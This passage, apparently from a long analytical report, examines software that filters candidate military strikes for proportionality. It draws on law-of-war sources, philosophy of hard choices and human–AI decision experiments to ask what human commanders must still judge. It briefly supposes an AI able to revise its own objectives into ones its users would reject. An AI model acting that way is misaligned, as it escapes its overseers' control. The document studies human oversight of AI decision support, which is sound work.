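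| Harm limit | Strikes that pass the limit | Strikes listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B, D, E | B, D |
| 0.2 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, D |
| 0.4 | All six | A, B, D |

Raising the limit to 0.4 would make a strike on the workshop lawful, but the software still wouldn't list it, because attacking the bridge would bring more advantage and kill fewer people. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would remove the headquarters from the list, so a commander who would accept five deaths there would lose a strike they could lawfully have ordered. With the limit at 0.2, a more cautious commander would receive a list that includes a strike they consider unlawful.

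One response is to set a loose limit, so that the software removes only strikes that no reasonable commander could accept. This would preserve the commander's lawful discretion, provided the designers could tell where reasonable disagreement ends. But the commander could no longer assume that every strike on the list was lawful and would still have to judge whether the harm was excessive. A label such as "legally cleared" next to the headquarters would therefore be misleading. A strict limit reduces the commander's work by removing doubtful strikes, but removing them settles cases on which reasonable commanders disagree.

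A similar problem arises when the filter checks whether a target is military at all. Sari notes that Norway's manual requires that a target be more likely than not a lawful one, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The ICRC's *Commentary* calls for more information even when there is only slight doubt, a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Sari thinks it is wrong to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the danger of a mistake. A filter could use a threshold that varied with both, but someone would have to decide how it varied.

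### Whether choosing from the list is enough

The argument's last claim is that the law requires the commander only to choose from within the range. Some legal scholars would reject this because they think judging proportionality is a form of legal reasoning that software cannot replace. They distinguish software that supplies information, such as the number of people in a building, from software that advises whether an attack is proportionate. Both can mislead, but they consider such advice unfit for judging proportionality even when the information behind it is sound.

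These scholars argue partly that a trained model classifies a new attack by its resemblance to earlier examples, whereas the law requires someone to judge each attack in its own circumstances. Two attacks can look alike in the data but differ in whether any civilians near the headquarters are taking a direct part in the fighting. The deaths of those who are would not count as incidental harm. The scholars add that a reasonable commander draws on training and experience shared with other officers, and that judging harm involves valuing human life, which they believe a machine without feelings or mortality cannot do.

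The objection about resemblance applies to trained models but only partly to the filter in the example, which follows written rules. A fixed limit of 0.2, however, is even less sensitive to circumstances than a model trained on thousands of cases might be. The objection about valuing life will persuade only people who think the way a decision is made matters as well as its outcome. Someone who cared only about the number of civilians killed would want to compare the errors of software with those of commanders.

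In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025), a legal scholar at Utrecht University, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation and crowd out ethical deliberation and legal reasoning. Dorsey argues that AI has accelerated a habit armed forces already had. One example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. The United States used such cutoffs for years and had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. The cutoffs determined who had to approve a strike and were never meant to define which strikes were lawful. But an officer who worked with a cutoff of ten every day could easily come to think of nine deaths as acceptable.

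The harm limit in the filter would have more influence than such a cutoff. A strike above the cutoff went to a more senior officer, who could still approve it, whereas the filter removes any strike above 0.2 from the commander's list. The commander then chooses one of the three remaining strikes, perhaps without ever asking whether five deaths would be excessive relative to the headquarters' military value. Choosing from the list satisfies the law only if someone has already made that judgment properly, and it is disputed whether software can make it.

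### The comparison with human staff

Commanders have never considered every lawful strike themselves. Sari describes NATO's targeting process as a series of filters. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, decides which kinds of targets planners may develop. Analysts then rank targets by their importance to the enemy, and other staff check the quality of the intelligence. A formal review determines whether each target is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. Weapons planners work out feasible ways to attack, and staff assess proportionality before a target reaches the prioritised list that the commander approves.

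A commander who approves that list relies on judgments by people they may never have met. If this is compatible with the commander's discretion, the defender can ask why using a filter that applies the same criteria would not be. Software's choices might even be easier to check, because it can record exactly why it removed the fuel depot, while a tired analyst may not remember.

The comparison is fair about the amount of narrowing, but staff officers have duties that software does not. Under the British test, a planner with discretion over an attack shares the legal responsibility for precautions, so the judgment passes from one responsible person to another. Staff can also notice when a rule does not fit. An analyst who hears that a funeral will bring mourners to the street behind the headquarters can raise it without being asked, but the filter will take the funeral into account only if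 someone has given it a way to record it.

Two planning staffs with different experience will sometimes disagree, and the disagreement can reveal a bad assumption. If every headquarters uses the same filter with the same limit, it will exclude the same strikes everywhere, and a mistake may go unnoticed. But consistent software would not become more tolerant of civilian deaths after a month of heavy losses, as a human staff might.

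The staff's legal assessment also isn't final in NATO's process. Sari notes that the commander's approval is a second legal check, and that the unit must positively identify the target just before attacking it. When a target appears unexpectedly, a small team may take all these steps in a short time. A filter used there would replace a larger share of the human judgment than in a process that several departments had already worked on for a week.

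Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the assumption that these systems merely assist their users. Drawing on reports of the Israeli military's use of decision-support systems since October 2023, they argue that software is now involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their concern also applies to the list design, because a commander can keep the final choice after software has settled most of the legal questions.

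### Whether the law requires a human judgment

States disagree on whether existing law requires a human to make the legal judgment for each attack. Most of the debate concerns autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts has been discussing under a United Nations weapons convention. A draft text from June 2026, which Sari analyses, states that upholding international law requires human judgment and control, but not constant direct control. It also calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human".

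Sari points out that these words could require a human to make the assessment personally, or could require only that a human be answerable for an assessment that a machine helped to make. Several delegations have objected that human judgment and control is a vague concept that does not clearly reflect an existing legal rule. In August 2026 the ICRC urged the group to adopt the draft as a basis for negotiating a binding treaty. Since the draft concerns autonomous weapons, adopting it would not settle how much of the judgment may already be built into a list of strikes given to a human commander.

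The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the stricter position that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and cannot delegate this to "machine processes". The paper excludes decision-support systems from its scope, but the rules it interprets bind anyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever tools they use. If its reading is right, a commander could not simply adopt a filter's classification of five deaths as not excessive.

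Other lawyers see software as a tool people use to exercise their judgment. Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place if they define its parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a human complete any step in targeting directly rather than through software. On this view, a commander who sets a limit and has a computer apply it has made a legal judgment, much as a commander does when giving a subordinate written instructions.

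Sari's own objection to the ICRC concerns timing. When someone activates an autonomous weapon and sends it to find enemy vehicles, no particular vehicle is yet the target. The duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack, so the user cannot fulfil it at activation. If only humans may fulfil it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari infers that the law lets machines perform such tasks if they can meet the required standard.

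This objection is much weaker against a human judgment in the list design. The commander sees a specific headquarters and an estimate of five deaths before anyone attacks, so the timing doesn't prevent them from judging whether the harm is excessive. Sari also accepts that if humans can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to be involved, other things being equal. The same reasoning would favour a human check on proportionality wherever commanders can judge it better than software can and have time to do so.

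Whether commanders judge proportionality better than software does is partly an empirical question. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make the contextual and value-based judgments proportionality requires, but the works Sari cites for this date from 2016 to 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Better software would strengthen the case of those who care mainly about performance, but it would not answer the ICRC's position that the proportionality judgment is for humans to make.

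### Checking the software's decisions

The filter may save little work if the commander has to repeat the software's legal judgment. Checking six candidate strikes is easy, but with six hundred, reviewing each removal would take longer than choosing among the remaining strikes. But a commander who reviews none of the removals leaves the software and the people who configured it to determine what is excessive.

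The law does not require the commander to check every strike the software removes, so the dilemma is less severe than it looks. The proportionality rule forbids launching disproportionate attacks. If the software wrongly removes the headquarters and the commander attacks the bridge instead, the commander has lost an option but has not broken the rule. To comply, the commander has to judge the strike they intend to order, so they can choose provisionally from the list and then examine that one strike closely.

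Removing a strike can matter legally when that strike would have achieved a similar advantage with less harm. Suppose attacking the headquarters two hours later would spare one life, but the software removed that option because someone had entered the wrong aircraft schedule. A commander who ordered the earlier attack would have missed a feasible way to spare a life. So the check should also cover removed strikes against the same objective, and any other removed strikes that offered a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. These would usually be a small part of the six hundred.

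This selective check protects compliance better than it protects the commander's discretion. It would not reveal a strike on a completely different target that the commander would have preferred but the software had wrongly removed as excessive. A loose harm limit reduces this loss, because hardly any commander would defend the strikes it removes for excessive harm. A strict limit increases the loss, and the commander could recover the missing options only by reviewing many more of the removed strikes.

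The check must also involve judgment, because reading "0.125, limit 0.2" and ticking a box would only repeat the filter's comparison. The commander would need to know who the five people are likely to be, how the staff arrived at the number, and what destroying the headquarters would achieve tonight. Automation bias or a lack of time could undermine even a well-designed check.

Designers could avoid having to judge how much civilian harm is excessive by having the software remove every strike expected to cause any. In the six-strike example, that would leave the list empty. Sari discusses a similar option for autonomous weapons, which could break off an attack whenever they detect a risk to civilians or civilian property, but notes that this would severely limit their usefulness. Avoiding all damage to civilian property would be even harder than avoiding deaths.

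### Approving the range in advance

Alternatively, the commander could approve the harm limit and the range of weights before the operation. The software would then apply the commander's standards, which would answer the objection that an engineer had made the judgment. Sassòli's view supports this, since the commander would have defined the parameters.

However, a commander may approve a number without understanding what it implies. A limit of 0.2 allows eight expected deaths for the headquarters, though the number sounds cautious. A commander who would refuse that strike at seven expected deaths does not accept the limit, because their own limit for this target is closer to 0.15. Before approving a limit, the commander could review invented strikes near it and say which they would refuse. If no single limit fit the answers, that would be evidence that a ratio could not express their judgment.

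Approving a general limit is also different from assessing an attack. Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once someone has chosen a specific military objective, because nobody can estimate the harm or the advantage without knowing the target and its surroundings. By that argument, a commander who approves a range of weights in advance has not yet assessed any particular attack. The ICRC requires users of autonomous weapons to assess all possible strikes before activation, but it similarly holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

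Advance approval works best for cases that are clear in almost any circumstances, such as destroying an occupied apartment block to hit one parked truck. A commander can reasonably tell the software to remove such strikes, just as they might tell a staff officer not to bring them forward. Advance approval works less well for the headquarters, where a fact that nobody considered on Monday could change the answer. If the building turns out to contain the pumps that supply a town's water, a score that counts only deaths from the explosion won't reflect that at any approved weight, so the commander or someone on the staff would have to look at the strike again.

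## What human judgment adds when no strike is better

In the six-strike example, the commander receives a list of three targets: the headquarters, the bridge and the ammunition store. If the filter has worked, none of these strikes is worse than another, so the commander's choice cannot make the result better or worse by the filter's own measures. A staff officer might reasonably ask why the system does not save time by choosing one at random.

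Tossing a coin would even score slightly better than some commanders. Suppose similar lists came up night after night. A commander who always chose the ammunition store would gain 32 points a night, with three expected deaths. Tossing a coin to choose between the headquarters and the bridge would gain an average of 32.5 points a night, also with three expected deaths. The estimates are too rough for half a point to matter, but the case for a human choice cannot rest on the scores.

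### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser wrote about such situations in a 1977 paper, *Picking and Choosing*. In their terms, people choose when a difference in their preferences determines what they take, and they pick when they take something without a reason for preferring it. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of someone who may take only one sweet from a bowl of identical ones and, not caring which, just takes one.

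In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that picking is easier than choosing, and he thinks government officials sometimes do well to pick. The stakes can be high even when someone picks. Ullmann-Margalit calls such decisions "small" only because the reasons are evenly balanced. A commander who had to attack one of two identical fuel trucks, with the same risk to civilians at each, could only pick, even though people might die.

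Unlike with the sweets, a small improvement to either the headquarters or the bridge as a target does not decide the choice between them. The commander has plenty of reasons for each, and the reasons differ. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011) gives a broader account that covers this case, in which people pick whenever reasons fail to single out one option and a cause unrelated to reasons determines the choice. For an officer looking at a screen, that cause might be that the headquarters appears at the top.

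Stone also distinguishes picking from tossing a coin. Everyone knows how a coin toss works, but when a commander picks a strike, other people don't know what led to that pick, and the commander may not know either. A coin therefore seems better if the commander is only going to pick.

### Chang's case for asking a human

Ruth Chang thinks people can do more than pick. In *Human in the Loop!*, she accepts that machines will increasingly make decisions for people, and she does not want to restrict the machines to giving advice. She proposes building machines that detect when options are on a par. The machine should then "halt its processing and await human input", as Wang quotes from the chapter.

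Chang stops there because of her view on when a commander may choose arbitrarily. Suppose a commander finds neither the headquarters strike nor the bridge strike better. If the commander is uncertain which is better, Chang allows a coin toss, because the choice is like one between two closed boxes. If the strikes cannot be compared at all, the choice is outside rational choice, and the commander may again toss a coin. If the word "better" is too vague to settle the question, the commander may arbitrarily make it more precise in either direction. Chang rules out a coin toss only if the strikes are on a par.

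Chang's argument for a human therefore depends on a disputed theory. Someone who agrees with John Broome that vagueness explains why no strike is clearly better could agree with Chang about everything else and still let the software choose at random.

Chang's rule also covers only what she calls intrinsic permission, which comes from how the options relate to each other. Other considerations, such as saving time, might still permit a coin toss between strikes on a par. An officer with ninety seconds to choose might toss a coin because both targets would escape during a longer deliberation. A commander whose options are like two closed boxes should usually try to find out what is in them before choosing, since the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

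According to *Hard Choices*, most reasons are "given", meaning that they hold whatever the person's attitude to them. The low number of expected deaths is a given reason for attacking the bridge. Chang argues that when the given reasons are on a par, a person, unlike a coin, can create a further reason by committing to a feature of one option. Someone torn between law and philosophy may commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and then has most reason to become a philosopher. Another person in the same position may commit to the financial security of law, and then has most reason to become a lawyer. Similarly, one commander might commit to disrupting the enemy's command and attack the headquarters, while another might commit to sparing civilians and attack the bridge.

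Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it a moment later. Given reasons limit what a commitment can do, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. If the strike on the vehicle workshop is excessive, the commander can't make it acceptable by committing to it.

Chang argues that an act of will can create a reason, though this may seem odd. She compares committing to stipulating what a word means. Someone who commits takes for granted that committing can make something a reason, just as someone who stipulates takes for granted that stipulating can give a word a meaning. She adds that beliefs, desires and plans cannot account for commitment, and that it is implausible to explain its effect by a principle outside the will. A sceptic could accept the comparison and still doubt that committing creates reasons,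 because people can take for granted that something works when it doesn't, as people who cast spells do.

People can also drift, taking the easiest option or the one that will please their parents without committing to anything about it. Chang considers drifting rational because the given reasons permit either option, but she told the student newspaper Cherwell, in *Ruth Chang*, that it would be a shame.

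That concession is awkward for the list design. An officer who orders the headquarters strike because it is at the top of the screen has drifted. If drifting is rational, it is hard to see what the officer's choice adds that a coin toss would not. Chang could reply that the officer at least acted intentionally and could have committed instead. But the design can only give the officer the opportunity to commit.

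### Whether software could make the choice

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Chang's theory to machine learning and concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve choices between options on a par. Developers train a system to optimize an objective function, a single score that cannot represent parity.

Goodman's example is a hiring algorithm. Its builders may want a given score to mean the same thing for men and women, and may also want the good candidates of each sex to receive the same average score. Goodman cites research showing that such conditions generally conflict, and argues that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people, as moral agents, can commit to one.

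The claim about scores is too strong, because an ensemble of scoring formulas can leave two options unranked. Goodman's argument also depends on the claim that software cannot commit, which in turn depends on Chang's account of the will. In the hiring example, people commit once to a definition and the system applies it to every applicant, which suggests a different division of work from the list design. If that is acceptable in hiring, a government could commit once to a weight of 4 and let software select the bridge whenever such a case arose. So the argument supports a human commitment somewhere, but not necessarily by the commander at the time of the strike.

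Goodman judges drifting more harshly than Chang does. He draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought the true moral issue in Nazi Germany lay with people who went along without conviction. For Arendt, he writes, drifting is evil when the ethical stakes are high. His objection is moral, so it is compatible with Chang's view that drifting is rational. It would apply to an officer who took the first strike on the list and to a government that never questioned a weight its contractor supplied.

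Wang instead describes the machine's limitation as an inability to resolve hard choices. A person resolves a hard choice by starting with no preference and forming one through deliberation, without learning new facts. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. By deliberating, the student could change what mattered most to him, so that the decision helped make him who he was.

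Software can easily pick, either by randomising or by falling back on a single weight. According to Wang, it cannot resolve a hard choice because no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives as people revise theirs. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but only within higher-level rules that humans wrote for human purposes. Wang claims this limit only for existing technology. It is also unclear whether anyone should want to remove it, since a system that could revise its objectives to settle a hard choice might adopt some that its users would never accept.

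Unlike Chang, Wang thinks that picking is sometimes fine, for instance between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Wang also doubts that humans should take over every hard choice, and includes military uses among the cases where handing decisions back may defeat the purpose of automation. On this view, whether a human is needed depends on the stakes and the time available. A strike that may kill five people is much closer to the student's choice than to the holiday.

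### When strangers bear the cost

Chang's main examples are careers, marriages and desserts, where the person choosing lives with the result, whereas a commander chooses which strangers to endanger. Ullmann-Margalit saw that such decisions might be different. *Opting* is about big decisions that transform a person's life, and it expressly excludes decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Sartre's student is an intermediate case, because his mother would bear some of the harm from his choice, but he knows her and would bear some of it himself.

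Suppose a survivor asks why the unit attacked the headquarters instead of the bridge. The commander could answer, "I committed myself to disrupting the enemy's command." That explains the order but gives the survivor no reason to accept it. If an officer with a different commitment had been on duty, the survivor's family might be alive and someone near the bridge might be dead.

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, extends the idea of commitment from individuals to groups. A company might commit to teamwork over individual efficiency, or a society to helping the people who are worst off. A commander could then be acting on the state's commitment instead of a personal one. That would help explain the decision to the state's citizens, but the civilians near the headquarters belong to another society and had no say in the commitment.

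A more modest defence is that the commitment need not justify the deaths. If both strikes are lawful and morally acceptable, the headquarters strike is acceptable before anyone commits to it, and the commitment only determines which acceptable strike takes place. This seems right, but a coin toss could determine that too, and the survivor would have no stronger complaint if it did. Chang's theory may give the commander a reason to act on, but no special authority over the people at risk.

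### Other grounds for a human choice

A human might still be needed for more ordinary reasons. But if a reason decisively favours one strike, that strike was already better, so the two were not on a par.

The commander may know something that the software does not. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that used Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one, Donovan recommended a plan that did not account for resource limits, and the players took half an hour to notice. In the other, army strategists in training drafted American responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator pointed out the omission.

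Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. The exercise about China does not clearly favor human judgment either, since a whole class missed the same point as the software. But the facilitator had seen earlier classes and knew what was missing, and a commander may have similar knowledge. Suppose the commander knows that ambulances need the bridge to reach the only hospital. The bridge strike may then be worse than the headquarters strike. A commander who rejects it for that reason has corrected a mistake in the list, which is a strong argument for having a human examine the list, but not for having a human choose between strikes that really are on a par.

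The campaign plan can also rule out a strike. If the army intends to cross the river next week, destroying the bridge would be a blunder, so once again the strikes were not on a par. But the plan may have come from a hard choice. Perhaps neither crossing the river nor besieging the city was better, and the general decided to cross. The reason to spare the bridge tonight exists only because of that decision. *Hard Choices* distinguishes commitment from "resolute choice", in which people stick to a plan they have already adopted. Following the campaign plan looks more like the latter.

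Sticking to a plan is valuable, but it requires a human only when someone adopts or changes the plan. Suppose that cutting off a garrison requires destroying two bridges on successive nights. If a coin flip decided each night between a bridge and some other target, the unit would succeed in those two nights only one time in four. Software could avoid this by storing the general's decision and ranking the strikes accordingly.

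Even when no strike is better than the others, superiors, courts and the public may want a person who can explain the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for deliberative and informed decisions whenever militaries use force, and warns against automating life-and-death decisions in practice while keeping humans nominally in charge. Wang adds that choosing at random breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and the outcome, which partly releases the agent from accountability.

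A commander who examines two strikes, finds both acceptable and tosses a coin to choose between them can still explain why the attack was justified, but not why it hit one street instead of the other. "It was chance" would be a truthful answer, and some bereaved families might prefer it to hearing that an officer had compared their relatives with someone else's and decided against them.

Respect for the people harmed is another reason for human judgment when no strike is better. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether people lose anything morally significant when they delegate certain decisions to AI, apart from any harmful consequences. One possible loss is that no human has thought about the people who may die and taken responsibility for endangering them. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a military that surrenders life-and-death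 choice to algorithms stops being a moral actor, but adds that humans and algorithms can share a choice. A commander could think seriously about the people near both targets and then toss a coin because neither group had a weaker claim to be spared. So respect is a good reason for a human to deliberate, but a weaker reason for a human to make the final choice.

### The case for a coin or a fixed rule

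A commander may favour one group of civilians over another. Suppose an officer distrusts the people of one district, and attacks the enemy's headquarters when it is in that district but the bridge when the headquarters is anywhere else. Every order comes from the list and has a plausible military reason, so reviewers could detect the prejudice only by comparing many orders, which could take months. Choosing by a fair coin would avoid this prejudice, but it would not correct a bias already in the list.

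Giving each group an equal chance is not obviously fair when the groups differ in size. If five people would die at the headquarters and one at the bridge, a coin toss would give all six the same chance of being spared. A rule that always selected the strike with the fewest expected deaths would spare the five and endanger the one.

Such a rule has other attractions. A government could publish it, courts could check whether officers had followed it, and no officer could bend it to suit a prejudice. But if saving four people always matters more than fifteen points of military advantage, the headquarters strike is worse than the bridge strike and should not be on the list. Anyone who believes that should change the range of weights, not add a tie-break. A state could still adopt the rule as a commitment, without claiming that the headquarters strike is worse. People would then make their choice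 when they adopted the rule, rather than when they chose a strike. However, the unit would give up the fifteen points every time, and an enemy who learned the rule could protect a headquarters by placing it among homes.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes good when autonomous machines leave no human fully responsible for an outcome. An officer who does not have to decide between two groups of strangers might avoid a lifelong burden. But soldiers who find killing easier to live with may also become more willing to kill.

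A coin toss can replace only the last step in the decision, not the work of noticing the ambulances or concluding that neither strike should go ahead. A military could have the commander examine every strike on the list, reject any that seemed wrong, and then toss a coin among the rest. This would secure most of what the other grounds call for and leave less room for prejudice, but it would leave out Chang's commitment and any reason for attacking one place instead of another. The case for having a human examine the strikes and be able to refuse them is therefore strong, but the case for having a human make the final selection is weaker and depends on how much it matters to have such a reason.

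### What a real choice requires

A military that wants a human to make the selection should expect the commander to do more than pick a strike, since random selection would be fairer. The commander first has to understand how the strikes differ. If three targets are marked only "acceptable", the commander has no basis for committing to one and no way to notice a missing fact. The commander needs to know as much about each target as a careful legal check of it would require. A simple test of this understanding is to ask what would be lost by choosing another strike. Human Rights Watch also wants military systems to stay within their users' cognitive capacities. An officer might be able to compare three strikes in a few minutes, but could hardly compare forty in that time.

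The commander also needs to be able to state a reason for the choice. "It was on the list" is not enough because it applies equally to all three strikes. But the commander need not show that the other strikes are worse, since worse strikes would not belong on the list. An adequate reason would be "I would rather accept less disruption than risk the family next door." "I have never trusted that district" would be unacceptable because the commander could not defend it to a superior or to the people who live there. Recording the reason before the attack would make it harder to invent one afterwards, although a prejudiced officer could still write down an acceptable reason and act on another.

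Software might help commanders to work out their reasons. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes an early-stage project, led by Goodman and including Chang and Wilcox, to develop personalised algorithms that recognise when senior commanders face hard choices, in war games and in real operations, and help them to decide according to their values. Such an algorithm might also learn to predict what its user will decide. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that a machine can predict a commitment but cannot make it for someone. If the screen displays "you would normally choose the bridge" and the officer clicks to confirm, the officer may only have drifted into the choice without committing to it.

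Finally, the commander must be able to reject every strike on the list, in practice as well as on paper. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure, cognitive limits and opaque software can together marginalise human agency even when a human formally keeps authority over the use of force. An officer who has to justify every refusal in writing, but never an approval, will probably refuse less often than one who has to justify both. Refusing may be the most important decision the commander makes. If ceasefire talks are due to open in the morning, perhaps none of the three attacks should go ahead, and comparing them with one another would not reveal that.

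## Confining the commander to the list

A commander can refuse every strike on the list. If the list is open, the commander can also order a strike that the software left off, which a closed list forbids. Most of the evidence comes from a computer game about forest fires and from experiments in which people identified objects in distorted photographs. In both tasks, people generally did better when software took options away.

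### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a closed list on 1,600 people, who played 16,000 games in total (*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 2025). Each game is played on a map of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. Every turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily to those with more trees. A tile burns out after three turns if the player doesn't put it out. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

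The researchers first trained an AI agent, a program that learned the game by trial and error, on 150,000 games. At each turn the agent scores every burning tile by how well the game is likely to go if the player puts that tile out. The software rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, always lists the tile with the best score, and applies a rule to the others:

list a tile if its score + a small random boost ≥ best score − ε

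The number ε (epsilon) sets how far below the best tile a listed tile can score. At 0.1, the list contains the best tile and any tile that scores within about 0.1 of it. At 1, it contains every burning tile, so the player gets no help. At 0, it contains almost no tiles except the best one, so the player mostly carries out the AI's choice. Players see the excluded tiles in faded colours but cannot select them.

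Players did best at distances of roughly 0.08 to 0.12. Their average reward was 29.65 per cent higher than that of unaided players and 2.31 per cent higher than that of the AI playing alone. The reward is roughly the negative of the number of tiles lost, so these percentages describe a reduction in losses. If unaided players lost 50 tiles on average, players with the list would lose about 35 and the AI alone about 36, so letting the AI play by itself would have brought most of the improvement.

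The gain over the AI is small but still notable. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that experiments typically fail to find people and AI together doing better than either alone. The gain was also statistically significant, but the researchers tried dozens of distances, and choosing the best one after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a small gain.

Testing every distance on enough people is expensive, so the researchers also designed a way to search for the best one. The search relies on the random boost, which ensures that a small change in the distance ε only slightly changes the chance of any particular list. Without the boost, a tile would appear on the list abruptly at one exact distance. The researchers prove that, for any number of tiles, these chances change in total by at most 2√2/(σ√π) times the change in ε, where σ sets the size of the boost.

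The average reward therefore cannot jump suddenly either, so games played at one distance help predict the reward at nearby distances. The search divides the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play at the midpoint of each half. It discards any part whose midpoint does much worse than the best one, splits what remains and repeats with more games at each midpoint. On the study's data, the search found a better distance than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over the range.

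### Why a shorter list helped

Unaided players did much worse than the AI, so most of the gain from using the list probably came from blocking poor moves. But this cannot explain how players with the list beat the AI, whose top-scoring tile was always available to them. They must sometimes have chosen a lower-scoring tile that was the better move.

The experiment did not isolate the cause of the 2.31 per cent. Information hidden from the AI is unlikely to account for it, because the AI received the state of the game itself. A likelier explanation is that the AI's scores were imperfect, especially between tiles that scored almost the same, and that people made different mistakes. Outside the game, people may have information the software lacks. A doctor learns things from talking to a patient, and an officer fighting a real fire may know which crews are short of equipment. The researchers'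 mathematical model allows for this by letting the human observe the whole situation while the software may receive only an incomplete description.

It also did not compare the players with a random pick from the same list. If the AI's scores had been accurate, picking at random would have done worse than always taking the top tile, so players who beat the AI were probably not just picking at random. This is modest evidence that people can improve the choice when software rates several options as nearly equal. But the game had better and worse tiles to find, and a commander choosing between strikes that are on a par has no best answer to find.

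Private knowledge matters more outside the game. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) remark in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it makes little sense to give people the final decision if they know nothing themselves about how the features of a case relate to outcomes. A commander may know, for example, that ambulances use the bridge. A closed list lets the commander use that knowledge to reject the bridge strike, but not to bring back a strike that the software removed.

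### Closed and open lists in earlier experiments

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that compared closed and open lists directly. In it, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers, sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories such as clock, oven and bear. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the image-recognition software was right 84.8 per cent.

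The software made its lists by conformal prediction, a method that uses examples with known answers to set the cut-off for inclusion. The designer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer, say 95 times in 100. A higher rate requires longer lists, which make the person's task harder. In the closed version of the experiment, people had to answer from the list, while in the open version they could also select "Other" and name any category. People with the closed list were right more often at every setting that performed competitively.

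An open list, which people may leave, can produce worse results than a closed one. Suppose the list contains the right answer for 95 pictures out of 100. People who may leave the list might get two of the other five right. If they also leave it for three pictures that they would otherwise have got right, they end up with one fewer right answer than if they had been confined to the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) explains that an open list works well only if people have a good sense of when to leave it.

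Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result in a similar way. With the open list, people gave a right answer that was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it. However, those wrong answers include wrong choices from the list, so the comparison does not isolate the errors caused by leaving the list.

A closed list can also cause people to make mistakes they would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm, and estimate it by counting cases where a person's own answer was right but the list left it out. Every setting that narrowed the choice caused some of this harm, and the settings with the highest average accuracy caused it in more than one case in a hundred. The estimate assumes that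 people who choose correctly from a longer list would also choose correctly from a shorter one that still includes the right answer, which no experiment can fully verify.

The value of a list also depends on the task. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that lists had some advantage when people labelled images unlike those the software had trained on, especially if the lists were short. On easy images, lists did no better than showing the software's top predictions, and sometimes did worse.

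Later work has mostly reused the 2023 answers instead of repeating the experiment. The 2024 study of counterfactual harm drew on them, and *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) did the same to study when to show people a list at all. No independent team appears to have replicated the comparison of closed and open lists. The case for closing the list therefore depends heavily on one experiment, which used one collection of pictures and did not set out to recruit specialists.

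### From fires to strikes

The wildfire game has one agreed score, the number of healthy tiles. The six-strike example has a different score for each weight, and the admissible set contains the headquarters (A), the bridge (B) and the ammunition store (D) because no single weight is correct. If a designer still applied the wildfire rule to the five lawful strikes, with a distance of 0.1 and no random boost, the software would rescale the scores so that the worst strike scored 0 and the best scored 1.

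| Weight | Strikes within 0.1 of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | A |
| 3 | A |
| 4 | A, B, D |
| 5 | B |

Only a weight of 4 reproduces the admissible set, and only if the options include the fuel depot (E), which the bridge outclasses. Without the depot, the scores at that weight would run from 17 to 21 instead of from 6 to 21. The same distance of 0.1 would then allow a gap of 0.4 points instead of 1.5, and only the bridge would remain on the list. Adding a poor strike can therefore lengthen the list.

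Increasing the distance does not always help. At a weight of 2, the radar station (C) scores 25 and the bridge scores 23, so any list taken from the top of that single ranking that includes the bridge also includes the radar station, which does not belong in the admissible set.

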